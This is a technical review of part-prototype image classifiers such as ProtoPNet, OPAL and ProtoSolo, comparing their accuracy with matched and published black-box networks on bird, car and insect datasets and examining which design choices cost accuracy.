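# Accuracy of part-prototype image classifiers compared with black-box networks

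## What is a part-prototype classifier, and what is it compared with?

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that bases its decision on how closely regions of a picture resemble learned example parts, called prototypes. Each prototype is a vector of numbers that stands for something like the head of one species of sparrow, and users see it as a patch cut from a training photograph. The network scores the best match for each prototype, adds up the weighted scores for each class, and predicts the class with the largest total. Because this sum is the actual computation behind the prediction, a user can check what each prototype contributed. Ordinary convolutional networks also end in a sum, but they don't show users what its terms stand for, and researchers call them black boxes.

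*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design as ProtoPNet. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) collected 53 papers from the literature that has grown around it, all from leading venues and 42 of them on images. Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether the readable sum lowers accuracy. They usually measure top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is the correct one.

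### From picture to score

Most of a convolutional classifier is its backbone, a stack of layers that slide small filters over the picture and record where each filter's pattern occurs. Deeper layers have a coarser grid of positions but a richer description of each one. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels typically leaves the backbone as a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each holding a long vector of features for its region. In ResNet and DenseNet, two widely used families, global average pooling then merges the 49 vectors into one average vector, and a linear layer multiplies that vector by learned weights to produce one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. These last steps are simple arithmetic, but the averaging discards position, and nobody knows what most of the averaged numbers represent.

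ProtoPNet keeps the backbone and replaces what follows. Two small extra layers first bring each cell's vector to a length of 128, 256 or 512, which Chen and colleagues chose by cross-validation. Next comes the prototype layer, with 10 prototypes per class and therefore 2,000 for a set of 200 bird species. Each prototype has the same length as a cell vector, so the network can measure the squared distance *d*² between any prototype and any of the 49 cells. It converts the distance into a similarity:

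similarity = log [ (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε) ]

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. At large distances the fraction approaches 1, so the similarity approaches 0. As the distance shrinks to zero, the similarity rises to a maximum of log(1/ε).

Every prototype now has a 7 × 7 map of similarities. Enlarging the map to the size of the image gives the user a heat map. For classification, max pooling keeps only the largest of the 49 values, so a prototype's score depends on its best match anywhere in the image. A linear layer without a constant term then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each class.

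A small case shows the arithmetic. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is 0.0001 (a value picked here for illustration), the first corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0195, since 1.0195 / 0.0196 is roughly 52 and the natural logarithm of 52 is 3.95. The second corresponds to about 0.31. Now suppose that the network knew only these two species and had one prototype for each. Let a match with a class's own prototype count with weight 1 and a match with the other class's prototype with weight −0.5, which are the values ProtoPNet starts from. The totals are:

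- clay-colored sparrow: 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23
- Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53

Softmax turns the difference of 3.76 into a probability of about 98% for the clay-colored sparrow. With the negative weights set to zero, the totals are 3.954 and 1.447, and the probability falls to about 92%. The predicted species is the same, and the shorter explanation is that the head in the image looks like the head in the prototype.

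Real sums are much longer than this. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet on birds and found that an average of about 1,350 of the 2,000 prototypes reached more than a tenth of the top similarity in a given picture. A user who is shown the five or ten strongest matches therefore sees only some of the terms in the sum.

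### Three stages of training

ProtoPNet learns from class labels alone, without annotations of parts such as heads or wings. Its backbone starts from filters pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Training then goes through three stages, which Chen and colleagues allow to be repeated.

In stage one, stochastic gradient descent (repeated small corrections computed from batches of images) adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, while the last layer stays frozen at the weights 1 and −0.5. The quantity to minimise has three terms:

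cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

Cross-entropy penalises wrong classifications. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of its class, averaged over all training images. Lowering it pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the correct class. The separation cost is the negative of the same average computed with prototypes of the wrong classes, so lowering it pushes patches away from those prototypes. The frozen −0.5 weights have the same effect, because a patch close to another class's prototype directly lowers the score of the correct class.

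After this stage, a prototype is a point in feature space with no corresponding picture. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class, so that the prototype can be shown as part of that image. ProtoPNet displays it as the smallest rectangle around the most strongly activated 5% of the image's pixels. Replacing the vectors can change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove that confident correct predictions remain correct if the prototypes move only a little.

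Stage three changes only the last layer, to remove reasoning of the form "this is species A because it lacks the marks of species B". With 200 classes and 2,000 prototypes, this layer has 400,000 weights, of which 398,000 connect a prototype to a class it does not belong to. The refit minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of those 398,000 weights, which drives them from −0.5 towards zero. Because everything else is fixed, the problem is convex, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

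Training does not always remove the negative weights from ProtoPNet's last layer. Schlinge and colleagues could not reach the intended sparsity when these weights started at −0.5, so they started them at 0 instead. Even then, their ProtoPNet for birds ended with roughly one negative weight for every four positive ones, with wide variation between runs. Elhadri and colleagues describe the last layer as constrained to positive weights, but the original ProtoPNet only discourages negative ones.

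Later designs change parts of this scheme. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, while ProtoPool lets classes share a pool of prototypes from the start. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors and instead treats the channels of the backbone's feature grid as prototypes.

### The three datasets

CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds) has been the main benchmark since ProtoPNet. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard split as 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, or about 30 training images per species. Stanford Cars contains 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, with 8,144 for training and 8,041 for testing. ImageNet-1K is much larger, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories that range from dog breeds to household objects.

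Identifying birds and cars are "fine-grained" problems, in which all classes share one body plan and differ in details such as a wing bar or a headlamp. Chen and colleagues chose bird identification because people explain such judgements by pointing at parts, such as the head and wing bars an ornithologist would name. Part-based explanations add much less when the classes are as different as trucks and teapots. CUB also provides bounding boxes, outlines of the bird and point labels for 15 body parts, so researchers can check whether a prototype that supposedly stands for a beak really lands on beaks. Stanford Cars has no part labels, so Schlinge and colleagues could run those checks only on the birds. After the first few papers, researchers kept using both datasets because they needed to compare new methods with old ones.

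This choice of test probably favors the design, because a classifier restricted to local matches loses relatively little accuracy when classes differ in small local features. A classifier that matches black-box networks on birds may therefore not match them on general photographs. Elhadri and colleagues note that use beyond fine-grained recognition remains limited. *ProtoQuant* (2026), which presents a newer prototype method, still treats CUB and Cars as standard benchmarks and adds ImageNet-1K to show that the method scales.

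ImageNet was also used to pretrain nearly all the backbones. *Birds look like cars* (2025) lists junco, pelican and albatross among the ImageNet bird classes that overlap with CUB. That paper also follows the common practice of cropping the CUB pictures to the bird before training. Both cropping and pretraining shift accuracy figures.

The size of the test sets limits how precisely the networks' accuracies can be compared. The sampling error is about half a percentage point for an accuracy of 80% on 5,794 images, and about a third of a point for 90% on Cars. Authors in this field print leads of a few tenths of a point in bold, but a lead that small is weak evidence that one network is more accurate than another.

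### What "comparable accuracy" is measured against

Authors of prototype networks often claim accuracy comparable to the alternatives, and the claim can rest on quite different alternatives.

The strictest comparison is with a matched baseline, a black box with the same backbone, pretraining, images and training effort but no prototype layer. The accuracy gap then measures how the prototype layer affects accuracy. It is the prototype network's accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points, so a negative gap means the prototype network is worse. Chen and colleagues ran this comparison for six backbones, training each baseline on the same cropped and augmented bird pictures as its ProtoPNet. Training effort is the hardest to match, because researchers have good reason to tune their own network carefully and little reason to do the same for the baseline. A poorly tuned baseline is less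 accurate, which makes the prototype network look better by comparison than it should.

Other claims compare part-prototype classifiers with the best published black box. This comparison is useful to someone who wants the most accurate bird classifier and wonders how much less accurate an interpretable one would be. It doesn't cleanly test the prototype layer, because the published networks also differ in backbone, image size and sometimes the labels they were given. Several of the rival models in Chen and colleagues' table used part annotations, which ProtoPNet does not.

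Many papers compare their part-prototype classifier mainly with other prototype networks. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), for instance, uses ProtoPNet and four of its descendants as its main benchmark. Schlinge and colleagues tested three prototype networks on the same ResNet-50 backbone, and PIP-Net was the most accurate on birds at 74.0%, ahead of ProtoPNet at 70.2% and ProtoPool at 67.3%. Their table doesn't include a plain ResNet-50, so the accuracy gap between PIP-Net and the black-box network is unknown under these conditions. All three accuracies are also probably lower than the original training recipes would give, because Schlinge and colleagues departed from those recipes and expected to lose accuracy.

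A single result can pass one of these tests and fail another. With the older VGG-19 backbone, ProtoPNet reached 78.0% accuracy on cropped birds, which was 2.9 points above its matched baseline (75.1%) but 7.1 points below B-CNN (85.1%), a published black box that also used the bounding boxes. The gain over the baseline in part reflects how weak VGG-19 was as a starting point. Conversely, several prototype networks added together may match a strong published model even though some of them are individually less accurate than their own baselines.

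### Must interpretable models be less accurate?

The comparisons matter beyond birds because they bear on a general belief about machine learning, that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, gives the usual version, in which rule sets, decision trees and linear models are readable but only modestly accurate, while deep networks are accurate but opaque. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, based a programme on this belief. Gunning and Aha (2019), writing about that programme, described an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability and illustrated it with a graph they called notional.

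Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. She objects that DARPA's earlier version of the trade-off graph was not based on data and had no units on its axes, and that a fair version would not compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network. She argues that because data are finite, many quite different models usually fit them about equally well. She calls all the models whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. As evidence she cites the prediction of criminal recidivism, where a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors.

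That evidence comes from tables whose columns, unlike pixels, are already meaningful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), an earlier review, takes a middle position. It says that complex models need not be more accurate on well-structured data, but that they tend to be when the function to be learned is complicated and the data are varied and plentiful. Recognising birds in photographs fits that description fairly well, if the pretraining images count as part of the data. Rudin accordingly makes a more modest claim about images, that "some forms of interpretability" can be added to a vision model without losing accuracy. Her main example is ProtoPNet, which she co-authored and describes as approximately as accurate as the networks it was derived from.

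Researchers still disagree. Schlinge and colleagues regard building interpretable models with black-box accuracy as an unsolved problem, and Elhadri and colleagues list uncompetitive predictive performance among the reasons people avoid part-prototype models. Outside image classification, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a small but real drop in performance, with a readable additive model scoring 0.900 on AUC (a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1) and the black box scoring 0.917.

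The Rashomon argument makes it likely that some readable and accurate model exists, but it doesn't show that this model has the form of a part-prototype network, a weighted sum of matched parts, or that gradient descent will find it. It also doesn't specify how much accuracy a model can lose and still count as accurate. Chen and colleagues call ProtoPNet's accuracy comparable to that of its baselines, with a loss of up to 3.5 points on birds. A reader who would accept a loss of only one point would have to call the same result a failure.

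## Does ProtoPNet match its own backbone?

Chen and colleagues ran their matched comparison on cropped bird images, using two backbones from each of the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families and training every network three times. The table gives the mean top-1 accuracy in percent with the standard deviation over the three runs, as published in 2019, and the accuracy gap in percentage points.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Baseline | Gap |
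|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 74.6 ± 0.2 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 ± 0.2 | 75.1 ± 0.4 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 ± 0.1 | 82.3 ± 0.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.4 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 0.1 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 ± 0.3 | 82.2 ± 0.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet is more accurate than its baseline on both VGG networks and less accurate on the other four backbones. The six gaps average about −0.8 points, but hardly any individual gap is close to that. On ResNet-152, ProtoPNet is 3.5 points less accurate, which means it misidentifies about 200 more birds in the 5,794 test pictures.

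Random variation between training runs cannot explain most of these gaps. Each mean comes from three runs, and the standard error of the difference between two means is 0.13 to 0.29 points. Five of the gaps are at least nine times their standard error. The exception is DenseNet-121, whose gap of −0.3 is only a little over twice its standard error, too little to rule out a tie after three runs.

The best single ProtoPNet reaches 80.2% accuracy and the best single baseline 82.3%, so someone who needs one network gives up 2.1 points by choosing the readable one. The gains on VGG don't change this, because the two VGG baselines are the weakest of the six, and even after the gain, both VGG ProtoPNets are less accurate than every ResNet and DenseNet baseline. Chen and colleagues reach higher accuracy by combining several ProtoPNets, but that no longer compares one network with its own backbone.

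### Reruns on birds and cars

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced TesNet, a successor to ProtoPNet, in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*. They retrained both ProtoPNet and the black-box baselines on cropped images of birds, which makes their paper a useful check on the 2019 results. They also report accuracies on cropped images from Stanford Cars.

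| Backbone | Birds: ProtoPNet | Birds: baseline | Gap | Cars: ProtoPNet | Cars: baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.2 | 73.3 | +3.9 | 88.3 | 87.3 | +1.0 |
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 74.7 | +2.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 | +0.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.6 | 82.2 | −3.6 | 88.8 | 92.6 | −3.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.2 | 80.8 | −1.6 | 88.5 | 92.8 | −4.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.0 | 81.8 | −2.8 | 87.7 | 92.0 | −4.3 |
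| DenseNet-161 | 80.8 | 82.1 | −1.3 | 89.5 | 92.5 | −3.0 |

On birds, every backbone's gap has the same sign as in 2019, and the mean gap is again small, at about −0.4 points. But DenseNet-121, which nearly tied with its baseline in 2019, now trails by 2.8 points, while the gap on ResNet-152 has shrunk by more than half. Gaps differ by up to 2.5 points between the two papers, although the standard deviation within each paper never exceeds 0.4. Three runs with one set of code and settings therefore understate the uncertainty in a gap, and the 2019 near-tie on DenseNet-121 looks like luck.

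For cars, Chen and colleagues say in the main paper only that ProtoPNet and its baseline differ by at most 3%, and they give the accuracies for each backbone in a supplement. Wang and colleagues' figures are less favorable. Three of the six gaps are larger than 3 points, and ProtoPNet is on average about 2.3 points less accurate than its baseline. They say they retrained the rival networks for birds but don't say so for cars, so the two papers may disagree because they used different baselines, different ProtoPNets or both. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) lists the same six ProtoPNet accuracies for cars. An independent rerun would be very unlikely to match all six to the decimal, so this table doesn't provide a second measurement.

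Differences in percentage points also understate the accuracy loss on cars. A baseline with 92.0% accuracy misclassifies 8.0% of the cars, while the corresponding ProtoPNet misclassifies 12.3%, about 1.5 times as many. The accuracy loss with ResNet-34 in the 2019 bird table is only slightly smaller in points, but the error rate rises from 17.7% to 20.8%, an increase of less than a fifth.

One attempt to reproduce ProtoPNet with its public code ended well below the published accuracy. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) trained it for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) with the default settings. On cropped birds, their VGG-19 version reached 75.1%, the same as the black-box VGG-19 in the 2019 table, instead of the published 78.0%. A version with ResNet-50, a backbone missing from that table, reached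 72.5% on cropped birds and 71.4% on cars. Xu-Darme and colleagues were testing whether the displayed image patches are faithful to the network's computation, so they had little reason to tune for accuracy. They also didn't train a black box, which might have been less accurate under the same setup too. Still, the shortfall on VGG-19 is about as large as ProtoPNet's published gain over the black box.

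### A 2025 comparison on insects

A more recent comparison comes from a group that includes two of ProtoPNet's original authors, Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin. Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, studied classifiers that combine photographs with genetic sequences, and in an appendix they compare image-only ProtoPNets with black boxes on three backbones:

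| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.06 | 78.32 | +0.74 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.47 | 84.01 | −3.54 |
| VGG-16 | 72.36 | 70.05 | +2.31 |

The pictures come from BIOSCAN-1M, a collection of over a million insect specimens, about 84,000 of which have a species label. After removing species with fewer than ten pictures, Bahng and colleagues had 41,660 pictures of 516 species. A few species account for much of the collection, so a network could score well on ordinary accuracy by learning only the common ones. For this reason, Bahng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions within each species, averaged over all species. These percentages are not directly comparable with the top-1 accuracies for birds and cars, but the gaps between prototype and black-box networks can still be compared in sign and rough size.

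Rare species have a large influence on balanced accuracy. A species with ten pictures has about two in the test set, and misclassifying one of them lowers the network's balanced accuracy by about 0.1 points. ResNet-50's lead of 0.74 points corresponds to about eight such mistakes. Bahng and colleagues report no deviations between runs for this table, so the ResNet-50 result is best read as a tie. The other two gaps are larger and repeat the earlier pattern, with ProtoPNet more accurate than VGG-16 but less accurate than DenseNet-161, the strongest of the three black boxes. The best ProtoPNet is again less accurate than the best black box, this time by 3.5 points.

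This ProtoPNet also differs from the 2019 version. It measures similarity by the angle between vectors instead of the distance between them, and it has 10 or 20 prototypes per class. Bahng and colleagues spent 36 GPU hours per ProtoPNet on an automated search for good training settings. If the black boxes received a less thorough search, the comparison favors ProtoPNet.

### Why do the VGG networks gain?

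ProtoPNet is more accurate than its own backbone on all three datasets when that backbone is VGG. With newer backbones it is less accurate, apart from a near-tie with ResNet-50 on the insect dataset. Researchers have not settled why, but the published results allow a partial test of four explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the VGG baselines were poorly trained. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) supports this. Its method takes an ordinary trained classifier and splits the weights of the last layer into prototypes that add up exactly to the original weights. The predictions stay the same, so the accuracies in the paper are those of plain backbones. These were trained with a deliberately basic recipe of 100 epochs of gradient descent, with random horizontal flips as the only augmentation. ResNet-34 reached 82.3% on CUB, the same as its 2019 baseline, but VGG-19 rose from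 75.1% to 81.2%, and the other three backbones improved on their 2019 baselines by 3.6 to 4.7 points.

Compared with these stronger baselines, the 2019 ProtoPNets are less accurate on all five backbones, by 3.1 to 8.2 points, and the gain of 2.9 points on VGG-19 becomes a loss of 3.2. The comparison is uneven because the ProtoPNet figures are the old ones, and a better recipe might have helped ProtoPNet too. The description of the recipe also doesn't mention cropping. Leaving images uncropped would normally make birds harder to identify, so it is unlikely to explain the higher accuracy, but a larger input size or better pretrained weights could. Still, the results show that a plain VGG-19 can do much better on CUB than the baseline ProtoPNet beat. The reruns by Wang and colleagues don't contradict this, since they followed ProtoPNet's data preparation closely and could have inherited the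 same weakness.

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for losses on cars. They write that skip connections, which carry the output of earlier layers past later ones, make it harder to learn features of parts. ResNet and DenseNet have skip connections and VGG doesn't, so the explanation fits the signs in both of the larger tables. But Wang and colleagues didn't test it by adding or removing the connections, and their own bird results are evidence against it. TesNet also relies on learned parts, yet it was 0.6 to 3.0 points more accurate than the baselines on the four backbones with skip connections. If skip connections cause a problem, a different prototype layer can overcome it.

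A third possibility is that ProtoPNet adds capacity, which a weak backbone needs more than a strong one. The parameter counts from Huang and colleagues make this unlikely. ProtoPNet enlarges VGG-19 and ResNet-34 by about 3% each, but the 2019 gaps are +2.9 for VGG-19 and −3.1 for ResNet-34. DenseNet-121 grows by about 8%, the most of the five backbones they counted, and gains no accuracy.

The last explanation is that the way ProtoPNet scores and trains limits its accuracy, so a better backbone can't help much. The narrow range of its results on cars suggests this, since the six ProtoPNets differ by only 1.8 points while their baselines differ by up to 5.5. Huang and colleagues add evidence from DeiT, a family of vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches instead of sliding filters over it. On cropped birds, the three DeiT baselines reach 81.2%, 82.2% and 82.5%,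 from the smallest model to the largest, while the ProtoPNets built on them reach 77.2%, 78.1% and 76.0%. The largest backbone has the best baseline but the worst ProtoPNet, which is 6.5 points lower.

Such a limit would produce gains on weak backbones and losses on strong ones even if VGG had no special property. This remains a conjecture, because none of these papers compared weaker and stronger backbones with the same architecture. The limit would also have to be specific to ProtoPNet's recipe, since TesNet exceeds it on the same backbones. If the baselines were also undertrained, the VGG gains would look larger than they are, while the limit would explain why ProtoPNet falls behind as backbones improve. Together, the two would account for most of the pattern.

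### What "comparable accuracy" covers

The claim of comparable accuracy was first based on an easier test. In the 2018 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten broad classes such as trucks and deer, and on only ten of CUB's species. Their network reached 89.58% on CIFAR-10, and a similar network without prototypes reached 89.30%. The difference is 28 pictures out of 10,000, and both figures are best results, not averages. They concluded that they "did not lose accuracy to gain interpretability", which is fair for that experiment. They kept the word "comparable" in the later version, where they tested on 200 species and the loss was as much as 3.5 points.

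The word is defensible for the 2019 results if it describes the average over six backbones, on cropped birds, against baselines trained on the same pictures. It doesn't apply to the best network of each kind, since ProtoPNet is behind in every table above. It also doesn't apply to whole pictures, where ProtoPNet is less accurate and Chen and colleagues report no baseline trained in the same way.

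If a loss of up to 3 points is acceptable, ProtoPNet passes on four of the six backbones in the 2019 bird table and fails on both ResNets. On the car figures from Wang and colleagues, it passes on three backbones, one of them exactly at the limit. With a 1-point limit, it passes on three backbones for birds and only on the two VGG networks for cars, and those passes depend on baselines that were probably too weak.

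## Which parts of the design cost accuracy?

ProtoPNet is less accurate than strong black-box networks, but comparing them cannot show why, because they differ in several ways. In ProtoPNet, each prototype must coincide with a real image patch, and only its best match in an image counts. Some later designs also make prototypes compete for each position, use fewer of them, or limit how much of the image each one can depend on. These constraints make explanations easier to read or trust, but they discard information that a black box can use. A few papers change one constraint at a time, which gives a more direct estimate of its effect on accuracy.

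### Projection onto training patches

Projection can move a prototype from the middle of a cluster of sparrow heads onto one particular head, with the pose and lighting of that photograph. This changes the prototype's distances to all the other heads and the similarities from which the network computes its class scores.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the damage, which they call Theorem 2.1. It concerns an image that the network classifies correctly before projection, and it makes four assumptions:

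- The image patch closest to each prototype is still the closest one after projection.
- No prototype moves far compared with its distance from that patch. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the limit. Prototypes of the correct class must also start within a distance of √(1 − δ) from the patch.
- All classes have the same number of prototypes, *m*.
- In the last layer, each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and weight 0 for every other class.

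Under these assumptions, projection lowers the logit of the correct class by at most Δ and raises any other logit by at most Δ, where

Δ = *m* × log [(1 + δ)(2 − δ)]

The prediction therefore cannot change if the top two logits are at least 2Δ apart.

The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) approaches 2 at both ends of the range and peaks at 2.25 when δ is 0.5, so its natural logarithm lies between 0.69 and 0.81. With ProtoPNet's 10 prototypes per class, Δ is 6.9 to 8.1, and the guarantee requires a gap of about 14 to 16 between the top two logits. Under softmax, a gap of 14 means odds of more than a million to one. The guarantee covers only images for which the network gives one class a probability of almost 1, and projection is unlikely to change those predictions anyway.

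A closer calculation under the same assumptions halves the required gap. The similarity to a correct-class prototype falls only if the prototype moves away from the patch. Under these assumptions, the squared distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + δ, so each similarity falls by at most log(1 + δ). By a similar argument, each similarity to a wrong-class prototype rises by at most log(2 − δ). With 10 prototypes per class, the gap between two classes shrinks by at most 10 × log [(1 + δ)(2 − δ)], so a gap of about 7 to 8 is enough, which still means odds of more than a thousand to one.

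Real networks also tend not to meet the theorem's assumptions. When ProtoPNet first projects its prototypes, the last layer still has weights of −0.5 where the theorem requires 0. The limit on movement is a bigger problem. In *ProtoSolo*, Peng, He and Chen (2025) trained a ProtoPNet without projection and measured the distance between its prototypes and the nearest training features, which is how far projection would have moved them. The distance was 1.36 on birds and 1.16 on cars. For any value of δ, the theorem allows a correct-class prototype to move at most about 0.17, so it probably doesn't apply to these networks.

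Its assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, however, and accuracy can survive projection without them. Peng and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the step, both for ProtoPNet and for their own network, ProtoSolo, which scores each class by its single best-matching prototype:

| Network | Birds: projected | Birds: not projected | Cars: projected | Cars: not projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
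| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 79.8 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| ProtoSolo | 74.8 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

ProtoPNet appears to lose 0.6 points on birds and 3.8 on cars, but both differences are doubtful. The projected result for birds, 79.2 ± 0.1, is identical to the 2019 result for ResNet-34, while Peng and colleagues give ResNet-50 as their backbone. If they took the projected results from earlier work, the comparison mixes two backbones. In their other experiments, a projected ProtoPNet with only one prototype per class reached 87.7% on cars, 1.6 points better than the full version with ten, so the true loss on cars is probably smaller than 3.8 points.

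ProtoSolo's own losses, 0.1 and 0.4 points, don't have this problem. They are small because its prototypes ended training only 0.01 away from the nearest real features, so projection hardly moved them. But these results may not apply to ProtoPNet, because ProtoSolo's prototypes are whole 7 × 7 maps of one channel, while ProtoPNet's are vectors for a single cell.

Some researchers have dropped projection. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) list several such designs, including ones built on vision transformers, and report that the usual justification is accuracy. They object that without projection a prototype no longer corresponds to any image patch, so its meaning is unclear. Evidence from ProtoSolo suggests that keeping prototypes close to real features during training would be a better remedy than dropping projection.

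### Max pooling and competition between channels

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each channel, whereas averaging uses every cell. Evidence spread along a whole wing therefore counts no more than one strong response, and a single noisy cell can determine the score. Training is also less efficient, because each channel's gradient reaches only the cell with the largest value.

Some designs add a channel-wise softmax, which converts the activations at each cell into shares that sum to 1, so two prototypes cannot both score high at the same cell. But the shares no longer reflect how strong the activations were overall, since they sum to 1 whether the cell shows empty sky or a vivid wing bar.

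In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) present a network that gives each class five channels as prototypes and classifies an image by how well its features align with a fixed direction for each class. They added OPAL's components in different combinations to a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional backbone. The table gives mean top-1 accuracy over three runs, on cropped birds and uncropped cars. The "extra layer" turns the backbone's 768 channels into five per class, and the "anchors" are the fixed directions.

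| Components added to the plain network | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| Max pooling | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Channel softmax | 57.4 | 48.9 |
| Max pooling, channel softmax | 54.6 | 31.9 |
| Extra layer | 82.3 | 86.3 |
| Extra layer, max pooling | 77.1 | 73.5 |
| Extra layer, channel softmax | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| Extra layer, anchors | 85.0 | 90.6 |
| Extra layer, anchors, max pooling | 82.0 | 85.5 |
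| Extra layer, anchors, channel softmax | 84.0 | 90.4 |
| All four (OPAL) | 85.6 | 90.3 |

Max pooling alone lowers accuracy by 4.6 points on birds and 12.1 on cars, and the channel softmax alone lowers it by 26.8 and 38.9. Random variation cannot explain losses of this size, since no standard deviation for these two datasets exceeds 0.9. The losses are smaller on photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, at 2.1 points for max pooling and 2.9 for the softmax.

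The anchors recover most of the lost accuracy. Each anchor is a vector with five equal entries in the channels of its own class and zeros elsewhere, so the anchors of different classes are at right angles to each other. The network scales its pooled features to length 1 and gives a class a higher score the closer its anchor is to those features. The anchors are fixed, so the backbone has to learn features that fit them. With anchors, adding the softmax lowers accuracy by 1.0 point on birds and 0.2 on cars, while adding max pooling still lowers it by 3.0 and 5.1. Adding both changes accuracy by only +0.6 points on birds and −0.3 on cars.

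Surprisingly, the softmax makes up for the accuracy lost to max pooling, even though it lowers accuracy when used alone. Carretero and colleagues plausibly suggest that without the competition it creates, the prototypes of a class all respond to the same spot. They measured this with a collapse score that is 0% when a class's five prototypes peak in five different cells and 100% when all of them peak in one. On birds, the score was 77.3% without the softmax and 1.7% with it.

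The anchors also give higher scores to varied evidence. If the features in a class's five channels have a fixed total length *r*, their alignment with the anchor is *r* when all five channels contribute equally, but *r*/√5, or about 0.45*r*, when just one does. A network can therefore raise its score by finding several different parts of the bird.

The two constraints improve the explanations. A consistency score measures the share of prototypes that land on the same annotated body part across images. On birds, this score is 40.3% for the anchored network without either constraint and 50.5% for the full OPAL, which is also slightly more accurate.

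The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the anchors. Carretero and colleagues don't report a network with the extra layer, max pooling and the softmax but no anchors, which would be the natural comparison for OPAL. They also don't test the scaling to length 1 separately. That scaling could matter a great deal after a softmax over 768 channels, where the average share is only about 0.0013 and an ordinary last layer needs large weights to use such small values. All variants trained for 30 epochs at the same learning rate, so some of the 26.8 points may reflect slow learning instead of lost information. ConvNeXt-Tiny was also pretrained with average pooling, which puts variants that switch suddenly to max pooling at a disadvantage.

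### Fewer prototypes

Using fewer prototypes shortens an explanation but gives the network fewer ways to recognise a species whose males and females look different or whose wings are visible only in flight. How much accuracy is lost depends on how much the prototypes of a class duplicate each other.

Atote and Sanchez (2024), in *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) for Explainable Image Classification via Prototypes*, tested this on birds by deleting half of each trained network's prototypes at random. For ProtoPNet they report the following accuracies:

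| Backbone | All prototypes | Half removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 73.23 | 72.88 | −0.35 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.18 | 74.13 | −3.05 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.42 | 75.50 | −2.92 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.40 | 75.29 | −0.11 |

Removing a random half of ProtoPNet's prototypes barely lowers accuracy on VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, but lowers it by about 3 points on the two ResNets. EPPNet, a version of ProtoPNet with a different cluster cost, loses about 1.5 points on each ResNet. Atote and Sanchez conclude that its prototypes are more meaningful, but EPPNet loses 0.61 points on VGG-19, more than ProtoPNet. They report only one result per network, and removing a different random half could give a different loss.

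Chen and colleagues prune prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because these prototypes usually show background. This should reduce accuracy less than deleting prototypes at random, and refitting the last layer afterwards could recover some of the loss.

Reducing each class to a single prototype lowers accuracy more. In the ProtoSolo experiments, a ProtoPNet with one prototype per class reached 72.6% on birds, compared with 79.2% for the full version, though the 79.2% may come from a different setup. Peng and colleagues also trained a ProtoPNet that had ten prototypes per class but counted only the best match, and it did no better, at 72.4%. The loss on birds therefore seems to come from basing the decision on one match rather than from having too few prototypes. ProtoSolo, which also uses one match but compares whole maps, recovers only 2.4 points.

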